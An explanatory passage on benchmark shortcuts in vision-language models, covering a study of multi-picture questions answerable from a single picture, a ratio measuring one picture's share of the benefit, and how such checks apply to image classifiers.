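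### Models that receive several pictures

A question about several pictures can have a similar flaw if one picture is enough to answer it. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 multi-picture questions from 19 benchmarks and found that 21.2% could be answered from a single picture and another 3.0% from the text alone. Two vision-language models did most of the checking, and a person resolved their disagreements. On a sample of 1,000 questions, human reviewers agreed with the verdicts about 83% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

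The researchers then replaced all the pictures, or all but one, with plain grey and measured how much of the benefit of the pictures a single one provided:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{accuracy with one picture}-\text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with all}-\text{accuracy with none}}$$

If a model scores 40% with no pictures, 60% with one and 65% with all of them, $\rho$ is 0.8. Unlike the mirage score, $\rho$ removes the effects of guessing and clues in the text by subtracting the accuracy without pictures. Across 23 open-source models, the median $\rho$ was 0.78 on questions that the check had rejected and 0.18 on those it had kept, so using more than one picture helps on the kept questions.

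Even on these questions, the models' mistakes suggest that they often relied on only one picture. For three models that Cho and colleagues examined closely, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the model had given when it could see only one of the pictures. Wrong options chosen at random would have matched 46% to 53% of the time. The gap was still 17 to 23 percentage points after the researchers excluded answers that the model also gave without any pictures. This evidence is indirect, since a model could process all the pictures and still reach the same wrong answer.

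Those three models were open-source, so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial ones. Cho and colleagues tested commercial models on 400 hand-checked questions, chosen because open-source models did poorly on them, and the best model scored 68%. Because of how the questions were chosen, 68% is not a typical score. It also does not show whether the model's errors came from neglecting some of the pictures or from misreading them.

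### What carries over to classification

An ordinary image classifier receives no question, so it cannot find clues in the wording. Without a picture, an ImageNet classifier could only guess among 1,000 equally common classes, and would be right 0.1% of the time. Its mirage score would be close to zero even if it relied on grass to recognise every cow. To find shortcuts in a classifier, researchers have to remove only the part of the picture that people would need, as Xiao and colleagues did when they tested networks on backgrounds alone. The rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital is a similar check.

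Vision-language models are more likely to reach high scores by unintended means when they classify pictures by choosing from a list. With four possible answers, a model can get 25% accuracy by guessing, and implausible alternatives make the right answer easier to find. A score from such a test is therefore not directly comparable with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

A model that scores well without the picture didn't need it to reach that score, but may still use the picture when it is there. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. To find out whether a model uses them, researchers need pictures that contradict the expected answer, such as Vo and colleagues' five-legged animals.
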